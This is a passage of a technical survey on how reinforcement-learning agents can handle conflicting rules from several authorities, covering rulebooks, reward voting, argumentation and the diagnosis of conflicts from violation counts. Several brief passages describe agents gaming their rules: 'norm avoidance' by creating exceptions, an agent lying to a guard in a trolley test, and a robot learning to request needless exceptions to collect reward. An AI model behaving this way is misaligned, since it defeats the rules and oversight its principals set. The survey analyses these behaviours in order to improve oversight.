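They are more critical of how others use specificity. Suppose you must cook on Monday but helping someone else cook is optional. These rules don't conflict, because you can satisfy the first by cooking alone, even though the second looks like a specific exception to it. The logic models one speaker whose demands change over time, so it does not show how to choose between several speakers.

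The three principles can give different answers, as these made-up hospital rules show:

| Rules | Higher rule | Later rule | More specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2020 the hospital board bans robots from the corridor. In 2024 the pharmacy requires robots with urgent medicine to use it. | Ban | Requirement | Requirement |
| In 2020 the pharmacy requires robots with urgent medicine to use the corridor. In 2024 the fire-safety office, which has the same rank, bans all robots from it. | No answer | Ban | Requirement |

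A legal maxim covers the second case: a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. This puts specificity ahead of recency, but that order can lead to a circle. Suppose three departments of equal rank issue these rules:

- 2020: robots carrying urgent medicine use the corridor.
- 2022: robots use the ramp at night.
- 2024: robots carrying medicine use the lift.

One night, a robot has to deliver urgent medicine. The 2020 rule beats the 2024 rule because it is more specific. The 2024 rule beats the 2022 rule, and the 2022 rule beats the 2020 rule, because in both pairs neither rule is more specific and the later one wins. As with the three inspectors, the pairwise comparisons form a circle, so no rule beats both of the others. Putting recency first would remove the circle, but every new general rule would then cancel earlier exceptions, and an authority could win a dispute by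 reissuing an old rule.

Comparing specificity also requires a shared vocabulary. Olson and colleagues assume a known hierarchy of actions, in which helping to cook vegetables is a kind of helping to cook. Authorities with separate fluents would first have to agree, for instance, that a "priority 1 package" is a kind of medicine.

### Rulebooks with open priorities

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a format they developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Each rule gives every possible run a number for how badly the run violates it. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

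Suppose a rulebook contains the fire-safety rule and the pharmacy's rule but doesn't rank them. When the lift fails, using the corridor and still arriving late is worse than breaking only one rule. But the rulebook doesn't settle whether it is better to use the corridor and arrive on time or to take the permitted route and arrive late. A weighted sum would favour one of these even if nobody had thought about the conflict, whereas the rulebook shows that nobody has decided between them.

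The vehicle still has to choose an action, so developers add priorities until every pair of rules has a ranking. In one experiment, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. When clearance ranked higher, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

In another experiment, two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more distance to brake before hitting the vehicle. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

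Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set the important priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, and manufacturers to choose the rest, instead of leaving these decisions to engineers. Their production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

They also prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference between runs that the rulebook already expresses: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. A new authority can therefore join without disturbing earlier decisions only if it accepts the lowest priority. This favours whoever wrote their rules first, which is the reverse of *lex posterior*, the principle that a later law overrides an earlier one.

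### Voting between reward functions

Authorities could also vote on what the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman test two voting methods meant to give each moral theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards. With authorities in place of moral theories, credence would correspond to an authority's share of the vote.

In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and receives a budget for each episode. At every step, it spends part of the budget on votes for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each learner is trained to maximise its own theory's rewards, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner can do better by changing only its own voting.

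The budgets remove any advantage from multiplying a reward function by ten, but they don't stop tactical voting. A learner that only slightly prefers one action may still use its whole budget to vote for it. In the trolley test with a single decision, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were in danger. When each episode contained two such decisions, the learners saved some of their budget for the second if the first mattered little.

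A second test offered a compromise. The agent could push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, the rewards are:

| Action | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option for both theories, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. Training was also often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman selected the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium.

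Variance voting calculates the votes from each theory's Q-values, which leaves no room for tactics. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, μᵢ(s) is the theory's average Q-value over all actions in state s, and σᵢ measures how much its Q-values typically differ between actions. Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the vote stays the same.

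If the choice in the table is the agent's only decision, the formula makes it divert the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Variance voting also produced this compromise in the experiments. In sequences of decisions, each theory's Q-values have to reflect what the agent will do under the joint policy. Ordinary Q-learning instead calculates them as if the agent will follow that theory in all later decisions. With this method, the agent often lied to a guard to reach the large man and then did not push him, which was bad under both theories.

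Variance voting protects against changes of scale, but an authority that writes its own reward function can still gain by lying about its rewards. Suppose the authority behind the deontological column has 60% of the vote. If it reports its rewards honestly, the agent diverts the trolley. If it claims that diverting is worth −3 instead of −1, the agent does nothing, which is what this authority likes best. This example is an inference from Ecoffet and Lehman's formula. They avoid the problem because they write both reward functions themselves.

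Whoever lists the available actions can influence the vote too. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. It would never be the best choice under either theory, but in many cases adding it changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In a single decision with five people on the track, the utilitarian theory would need about 89% of the credence for the agent to divert the trolley, up from 50% without the extra action. Most of the variation in the theory's rewards now comes from the doomsday action, so the difference between one and five people has little effect on the vote. Nash voting did not have this problem.

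Splitting an authority in two can also change which side wins. Under a rule that Ecoffet and Lehman reject, each theory's budget is proportional to its credence, and a vote's strength is the square root of the budget spent on it. A theory with 40% of the credence then loses to one with 60%, since √0.4 is about 0.63 and √0.6 about 0.77. If the smaller theory splits into two halves with identical preferences, their combined vote is 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and they win. A hospital department could gain influence in the same way by registering as two offices. Ecoffet and Lehman prevent this by giving every theory an equal budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

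They also consider choosing one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and acting on it. For the hospital, a daily draw would provide the even split between corridor trips and late deliveries that fixed penalties cannot. But a theory with a credence of 0.1% has a 63% chance of being chosen at least once in a thousand draws, which is dangerous if acting on it would be disastrous.

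The experiments used small grid worlds with one training run per variant, so they illustrate how the methods behave but provide little evidence of the methods' reliability.

### Arguments between stakeholders

Sometimes a conflict disappears because one of the rules does not apply. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose an adviser that can detect this. It stores the norms of each stakeholder and builds arguments from them. Their example is a smart home that notices a teenager smoking marijuana:

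- The family's norms support telling the parents but not the police.
- The manufacturer's norms support protecting the customers' privacy, so they also oppose calling the police.
- The law's norms support calling the police.
- The child argues that smoking for medical purposes is not illegal.

The home's sensors indicate that the use is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. If the use were medical, the child's argument would defeat the law's, and nobody would have to rank the stakeholders. Smoking counts as "bad behaviour" for the family and "illegal behaviour" for the law, and different duties follow from each label. The adviser can connect the two labels because both sets of norms start from the same observation.

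If the use is recreational, two consistent positions remain, the law's and the one shared by the family and the manufacturer. The adviser compares the values behind them, using an order that puts legality first and health last. Liao and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Under the "democratic" principle, a position wins if, for every value on the other side, it has one at least as important. The law's position wins this way, so the home calls the police. The "elitist" principle compares the least important value on each side, which is health for both, so the result is a tie.

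Liao and colleagues take the order of values as given. If privacy came first, the same arguments under the democratic principle would keep the police out. In a later version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao and colleagues, 2023), the adviser first checks whether the arguments settle the matter, then combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint knowledge does, and only then applies rules about which stakeholder prevails.

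*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* connects such an adviser to a learning agent. Avatars, sets of rules that represent the stakeholders, debate whether each norm applies in the current situation, because the stakeholders could not answer quickly enough. The agent then learns to do its task while respecting the norms that apply. The thesis tests two versions of this design in a purpose-built simulation of an autonomous taxi.

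The thesis also criticises the original adviser because building the arguments takes a lot of computation and the adviser cannot handle uncertain outcomes. Stored norms may also reveal confidential information, such as a manufacturer's private agreements, so stakeholders may withhold their arguments. Without a relevant argument, the adviser could reach the wrong conclusion. A learning agent may also deliberately create an exception to escape a norm, which the thesis calls "norm avoidance".

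### What the authorities must agree on first

| Method | What must be settled beforehand | Who has to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalties | How many breaches of one rule outweigh a breach of another | The authorities together, or the builder if they do not |
| Legal principles | The rank of each authority, the order of the principles and a shared vocabulary | A body that all the authorities accept as superior |
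| Rulebooks | The priorities between different authorities' rules | Regulators for safety and liability, and manufacturers for the rest, according to Censi and colleagues |
| Voting | Each authority's share of the vote and the list of actions | The system designer, perhaps after a survey of stakeholders, according to Ecoffet and Lehman |
| Argumentation | The facts that all sides accept, and an order of values or stakeholders | Left open by Liao and colleagues, who assume that the order exists |

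None of these experiments seems to have involved independent authorities. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the reward functions for both of their theories, and Censi and colleagues tested rulebooks on their own company's planner. Liao and colleagues themselves wrote the norms of the family, the manufacturer and the law. A proper test would need at least two organisations that write their rules separately, use their own sensors and have something to lose when the agent breaks a rule.

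## What an unresolved conflict looks like in a trained agent

Training runs normally and produces a policy even if nobody has settled a conflict beforehand. The authorities then have to work out from the agent's behaviour that their rules clash, which is difficult because too little training, a badly chosen penalty or a faulty sensor can cause the same behaviour.

### Why nobody gets a warning

In the experiments of De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent sends each action to the simulator, which sends the new state of the world to both the agent and the bolt. The bolt updates its automata and sends their states to the agent, along with any rewards. The agent sends nothing to the bolt, so the bolt has no access to the agent's Q-values, which would show how the agent compared its options.

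Training cannot end with the result "impossible" either, because some policy is optimal whatever the penalties are. The learner only finds policies that earn more or less reward.

The 2019 training program distinguishes three ways for an episode to end: the agent satisfies the specification, reaches a state from which it can no longer satisfy any formula, or runs out of steps. A builder could record how often each happens, and many endings of the last two kinds would be a first hint of trouble. But an agent that keeps one rule and breaks another would not trigger the second ending, because it can still satisfy one formula.

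An authority can count breaches of its own rule because it has the rule's fluents and automaton. Suppose the fire-safety office counts 200 trips through the forbidden corridor in 1,000 deliveries. The robot may have had to choose between the corridor and a late delivery, but it's also possible that the penalty is too small, the robot needs more training, or a sensor confuses the ramp with the corridor. The pharmacy's records would help to narrow this down, but the definition of a restraining bolt doesn't give the fire-safety office access to them. This difficulty is an inference from the definition, because in the published experiments one group of researchers sees all the counts.

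### The symptoms

The clearest documented symptom is inaction. In an experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, a merchant had only one rule, to stay out of dangerous squares, and that rule conflicted with its task. The merchant circled near its home. It broke no rule, so the problem would have shown only in the missing task reward and the episodes that timed out.

The merchant could not circle in the "pacifist" experiment because Neufeld and colleagues made it keep moving towards the market. A builder who adds a similar constraint to speed up training could unknowingly hide a conflict.

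An agent may circle for reasons other than a conflict, for example to collect rewards for compliance or because its priorities change from place to place. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) studies the second cause. If a robot puts punctuality first in the lobby and fire safety first at the junction, it may head for the corridor, turn back at the junction, and repeat this forever. To detect such cycles, the method gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then calculates the value of every state under the combined policy. If a state has a value of 0, the agent can never reach the goal from there.

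The same test would flag the circling merchant if the market were set as the goal. A builder without a model could estimate the result by running the policy from many starting states. The method assumes that some conflict-free policy exists, which would mean that any dead end comes from how the policies were combined. With a restraining bolt, though, the rules themselves may cause the dead end.

An agent can also keep one rule and sacrifice another. The PPO agents in Pac-Man did this when the vegan norm conflicted with the hungry norm, as the researchers' ranking intended. If two authorities each saw only the counts for their own rule, one would conclude that its rule was working while the other would conclude that its rule was failing, though this scenario is an inference.

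The DQN agents broke each norm some of the time. More detailed figures from Neufeld and colleagues show that they rarely broke both in the same game, which the averages alone don't reveal. By a rough calculation, the agents broke only the hungry norm in 40% of games, only the vegan norm in 8%, both in 1%, and neither in the rest. They also lost most of their games.

Both learners had the same penalties, which shows that the outcome can depend on the algorithm. It could also depend on the random seed, which determines the chance events in a training run. Neufeld and colleagues report averages over 20 policies, which could hide differences between seeds. An average of 0.41 hungry breaches per game could mean that every policy broke the norm in 41% of its games, or that about eight of the 20 broke it in nearly every game. Such differences are most likely when two policies earn almost the same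 total reward, because small errors in the Q-values can then determine which one the agent learns. Similarly, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) note in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that when objectives are combined in a weighted sum, a small change in the weights can lead to very different behaviour after retraining.

| Symptom | Evidence from restraining bolts | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
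| Inaction | Documented for a conflict between a rule and the task | Task reward and episodes that time out |
| One rule sacrificed | Documented, but the researchers intended it | Violation counts for all the rules |
| Several rules partly broken | Documented | Violations in each episode, not only averages |
| Collapse of the task | Documented, though the penalties may have contributed | Task reward |
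| Results vary with the algorithm | Documented | Two learners with the same penalties |
| Results vary with the random seed | Inferred | Separate results for each training run |

### Other causes of the same symptoms

Too little training is the simplest explanation other than conflict. Before their main experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained agents for up to 20 million steps to see how much training each set of norms required. DQN needed only 2.5 million steps for the vegan norm, while PPO needed 20 million for the hungry and vegan norms together. When the set also included permission to eat the blue ghost, PPO did better than DQN at lower step counts, but DQN caught up at 20 million. Someone who stopped earlier might have blamed the conflict for a difference between the algorithms that more training would remove.

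If a penalty is too low, raising it should reduce breaches of that rule without causing more breaches of another. With the vegan norm alone, higher penalties led to fewer breaches and lower scores until both levelled off. When the hungry norm was also in force, a very high vegan penalty also led to more breaches of the hungry norm, which is typical of a conflict.

A faulty sensor can produce the same pattern. Suppose it falsely reports a corridor breach on 10% of the robot's trips up the ramp. With a corridor penalty of 40, the robot's average penalty for taking the ramp is 4 per trip. If the fire-safety office raises the corridor penalty to 400, that average rises to 40, and the robot may switch to a slower route that makes it late. Recorded breaches then fall and late deliveries rise, although the robot could have followed both rules by taking the ramp. To rule this out, someone has to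 compare a sample of the recorded breaches with an independent source, such as camera footage.

| Cause | Effect of more training | Effect of a higher penalty for the broken rule | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between rules | Breaches level off above zero | Fewer breaches of this rule, more of another | The breaches are real |
| Too little training | Fewer breaches, with no increase elsewhere | Hard to predict | The breaches are real |
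| Penalty too low | Little change | Fewer breaches, with no increase elsewhere | The breaches are real |
| Faulty sensor | Little change | Can look like a conflict | Some breaches did not happen |

These patterns are typical, but they aren't strict tests. For example, a learner can also get stuck and stop improving even though a better policy exists.

### A worked diagnosis

A builder can look for a conflict by comparing violation counts in three stages:

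1. Train the agent on each rule alone and record the lowest violation count for that rule.
2. Train the agent on all the rules together and compare the counts.
3. Vary the penalties and see whether one count falls as another rises.

Let Nᵢ\* be the lowest expected number of breaches of rule i that any policy can achieve, and let Nᵢ(π) be the number under the jointly trained policy π. The difference

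Nᵢ(π) − Nᵢ\*

is the excess for rule i. It can't be negative. If it is zero for every rule, the agent keeps each rule as well as it could keep that rule alone. If it is positive, the third stage helps to find out why.

The following figures are made up and assume perfect training. They use the earlier hospital example, in which a delivery is worth 100, using the corridor adds 20 and running late adds 80. The lift fails on 200 of 1,000 deliveries, and the robot may refuse an order.

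| Rules in training | Corridor penalty | Lateness penalty | Corridor breaches | Late deliveries | Refused orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire safety only | 40 | none | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pharmacy only | none | 160 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 160 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 160 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 80 | 160 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 120 | 160 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 160 | 320 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

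The first two rows show that the robot can keep either rule perfectly on its own. In the third row, the corridor rule has an excess of 1,000 breaches. Raising the corridor penalty from 10 to 40 removes 800 of them without making any delivery late, so those 800 happened because the penalty was too low.

The other 200 breaches remain when the penalty doubles to 80. At a penalty of 120 they disappear, but 200 deliveries are now late. This is the sign of a conflict, and 200 is also the number of deliveries on which the lift failed.

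The method can mislead. In the last row, both violation counts are zero because the robot refuses orders, as it did when the two authorities kept doubling their penalties. The builder therefore also has to record the task results.

The single-rule runs can mislead in a similar way. The robot with only the fire-safety rule never breaks it but is always late, and the circling merchant also keeps its only rule. A low violation count for one rule shows that the agent can follow that rule, but not that it can do anything useful at the same time.

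### What the Pac-Man counts add

Neufeld and colleagues report breach counts for each norm alone and for the two together, though they did not present these results as a diagnosis. For PPO, breaches of the vegan norm rose from 0.005 to 1.03 per game when the hungry norm was added, which fits a conflict that forces the agent to eat one ghost.

Hungry breaches, however, fell from 0.056 with the hungry norm alone to 0.036 with both norms, which would be impossible if 0.056 were the true minimum. The agents with both norms trained for 20 million steps and the others for 10 million, and the penalties also differed. A count from a single-rule run is therefore only an estimate of Nᵢ\*, and a builder should give all the runs the same amount of training.

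For DQN, the two excesses add up to only about 0.37 breaches per game, because so many games ended before the hungry deadline. As in the hospital, poor task performance makes the conflict look smaller than it is.

### Choosing the penalties to test

The results also depend on which penalties the builder tries. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) distinguishes three cases for two objectives. In the first, the objectives are aligned, and one policy is best for both. In the second, they conflict, but two policies and mixtures of them cover all the best trade-offs. In the third, the best trade-offs lie on a curve, so covering them requires further policies in between.

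The hospital is an example of the second case. As the corridor penalty rises past 100, all 200 breaches move from one rule to the other at once. Testing only a few penalties would still reveal this conflict but could miss useful compromises in the third case. With more than two objectives, some pairs may be aligned while others conflict.

Testing rules in pairs is not enough either, as the example of the three inspectors showed, so the agent has to train on all the rules together. If breaches remain, the builder can retrain the agent with one rule left out at a time. If the breaches stop whichever of the inspectors' rules is left out, all three are part of the conflict. This resembles the search for a minimal unsatisfiable core, but it uses training runs instead of formulas, so it can also find conflicts that come from the environment.

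The main drawback of the diagnosis is the amount of computation. The hospital table has seven rows, so training 20 policies per row for five hours each, as in the longest Pac-Man runs, would take 700 hours on one processor core. Testing every combination of five penalties for each of four rules would require 625 joint settings. A builder who searches for penalties by sampling, as Neufeld and colleagues did, already has the counts for many joint settings and only needs to add the single-rule runs.

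### Recent methods for finding conflicting objectives

Some conflicts may be predictable before training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) investigates this for language models that learn from people's preferences between responses, using two measurements. The first is the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives' rankings disagree among pairs of responses ranked under both. The second is the correlation between a model's scores on the two objectives when it answers a set of prompts before this training.

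For a restraining bolt, one could compare pairs of episodes instead of pairs of responses, and count how often one episode does better on the fire-safety rule and the other does better on the pharmacy's rule. Without any penalties, the hospital robot would deliver late every time and never use the corridor, so all its episodes would have the same violation counts. The builder would therefore need episodes from a robot that also tries other routes.

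Mone and colleagues address a different problem: policies with similar scores can behave very differently. In one of their examples, a submarine must balance the value of the treasure it collects against the time it takes. Two policies may score almost the same even though one always goes left and the other always goes right. The direction matters if, for example, one side belongs to another country.

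The method first trains policies with different weights and records 50 runs of each. A neural network then turns every run into a list of numbers that summarises its states and actions, and the method averages these lists for each policy. Finally, it looks for pairs of policies with similar scores but very different behaviour, and a person has to judge whether the difference matters.

This could reveal how violations are distributed, which a total count doesn't show. Two hospital robots might both be late 200 times, but one might spread the delays across all wards while the other always delays the same ward.

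One of these works studies language models, and the other uses small grid worlds and simulated robots with ordinary objectives, so neither provides evidence about restraining bolts. Their methods could probably be adapted to bolts, since a bolt with several rules also has several objectives, but it is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

### Separate records for each rule

The multi-objective version of the normative bolt gives each rule its own Q-function, which preserves information that a single total would lose. Suppose the lift has failed and the penalties are 40 and 160. The corridor route has a fire-safety Q-value of −1 and a pharmacy Q-value of 0, while the permitted route has 0 and −1, which means each route breaks exactly one rule. A single Q-function would contain only the weighted totals of −40 and −160, combined with the task reward.

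A program could use such values to report a conflict whenever no action is best for every rule. However, it would need Q-functions that describe the best policy for each rule alone. Q-functions for the jointly trained policy can hide the conflict. In the lobby, for instance, every action might have a fire-safety value of about −1 because the robot will later use the corridor whatever it does now. The breach then looks unavoidable, although the robot could prevent it by accepting a late delivery. The single-rule runs from the diagnosis would provide suitable Q-functions, at least for the states those agents explored well.

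Neufeld and colleagues also plot separate training curves for the task and for each of two norms. Authorities could use similar curves to see whether breaches of one rule increase as breaches of another decrease.

Keeping a violation log after training should take little extra work, because the bolt has to keep running anyway to supply the automaton states that the agent's policy needs as input. The log becomes much more useful if each entry also records the state of the other rules and the relevant circumstances. In the third row of the hospital table, 800 of the 1,000 corridor breaches occur while the lift is working, whereas all 200 in the fourth row occur while it is out of order. Someone reading a joint log could see this difference without retraining the agent.

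Such a log contains only events that count as breaches, so it would be empty for the circling merchant. The normative supervisor can also leave an unranked conflict out of its log. Authorities that share entries may reveal confidential information, in which case they might ask a third party to compare the logs.

### Explaining a decision

A log shows which rule the agent broke but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents a method for answering such "what if" questions about an agent that plans with several temporal rules. The rules have priorities, and rules of equal priority also have weights.

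In their example, a robot goes shopping for its owner. It has two rules:

- Leave the shop with the object: ◇(leftStore ∧ holding)
- Never leave with an object it has not bought: □¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

The second rule has the higher priority. If the robot has enough money, it picks up the object, pays and leaves. Otherwise, the rules conflict, and it leaves without the object.

The owner might then ask why the robot never left the shop with the object. To answer, the program looks for the best alternative run in which the robot does leave with it, and compares the rules broken in the two runs. The real run breaks the first rule. In the alternative, the robot takes the object without paying, which breaks the second. The program's answer is that getting the object would have meant breaking a more important rule.

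The program also looks for the smallest set of facts that proves each breach. For the alternative run, three facts about the last step are enough: the robot has left the shop, is holding the object, and has not bought it.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, turn such comparisons into ordinary sentences. A user can ask about the agent's rules, what it did, how far it broke the rules, and why.

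This is close to what authorities with conflicting rules would need, but the method does not carry over directly to a restraining bolt. It requires a deterministic model of the environment and an agent that knows its rules. A Q-learning agent has no such model and never sees the formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues also say their planner is practical only for simple problems, and they leave uncertain environments to future work.

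A builder could get a similar explanation for why the robot uses the corridor by retraining it, raising the corridor penalty until it stops, and seeing what else changes. In the hospital table, 200 deliveries become late. If the new policy had kept both rules and completed the same deliveries, a conflict between the rules would not explain the original breaches.

### Referring the choice to a person

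The agent could also stop and ask a person which rule to break. Neufeld and colleagues did not include such an agent in their experiments with restraining bolts, though they cite a 2023 paper by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin on learning to identify dilemmas and settle them using users' preferences. The rest of this account is an inference from how the bolts work.

One option is to add "ask" to the robot's list of actions, with a small penalty c so that it does not ask all the time. Suppose the person always approves the corridor, and approval cancels the corridor penalty of 40. When the lift fails, using the corridor without asking is worth 80 and asking first is worth 120 − c, so the robot asks if c is below 40.

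On ordinary days, obeying both rules is worth 100. If the person approves every request without checking, asking is worth 120 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, so the robot will ask for an unnecessary exception whenever c is below 20. Either c has to be between 20 and 40, or the person has to refuse requests when the lift is working. Adding the option to ask therefore introduces another weight that someone has to set.

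The alternative is a separate program that detects conflicts and stops the robot, for example by comparing the Q-functions for the individual rules. This avoids the incentive to ask for exceptions, but errors in the Q-values would cause false alarms. Suppose the lift fails on 10 of 1,000 deliveries, and the program detects all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. About 50 of its 60 requests would then be unnecessary, and the person might start approving them without looking.

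Waiting for an answer favours prohibitions over deadlines, so the timing of the reply matters too. If the medicine is due in 20 minutes and the corridor route takes five, the person must reply within 15 minutes for the delivery to be on time.

When the lift fails on 200 of 1,000 deliveries, the person would have to answer the same question 200 times. It would be more practical for the authorities to agree on one answer for all days when the lift is out. The builder could then add that answer to the bolt as a ranking or a permission, and reserve the requests for conflicts nobody has considered.
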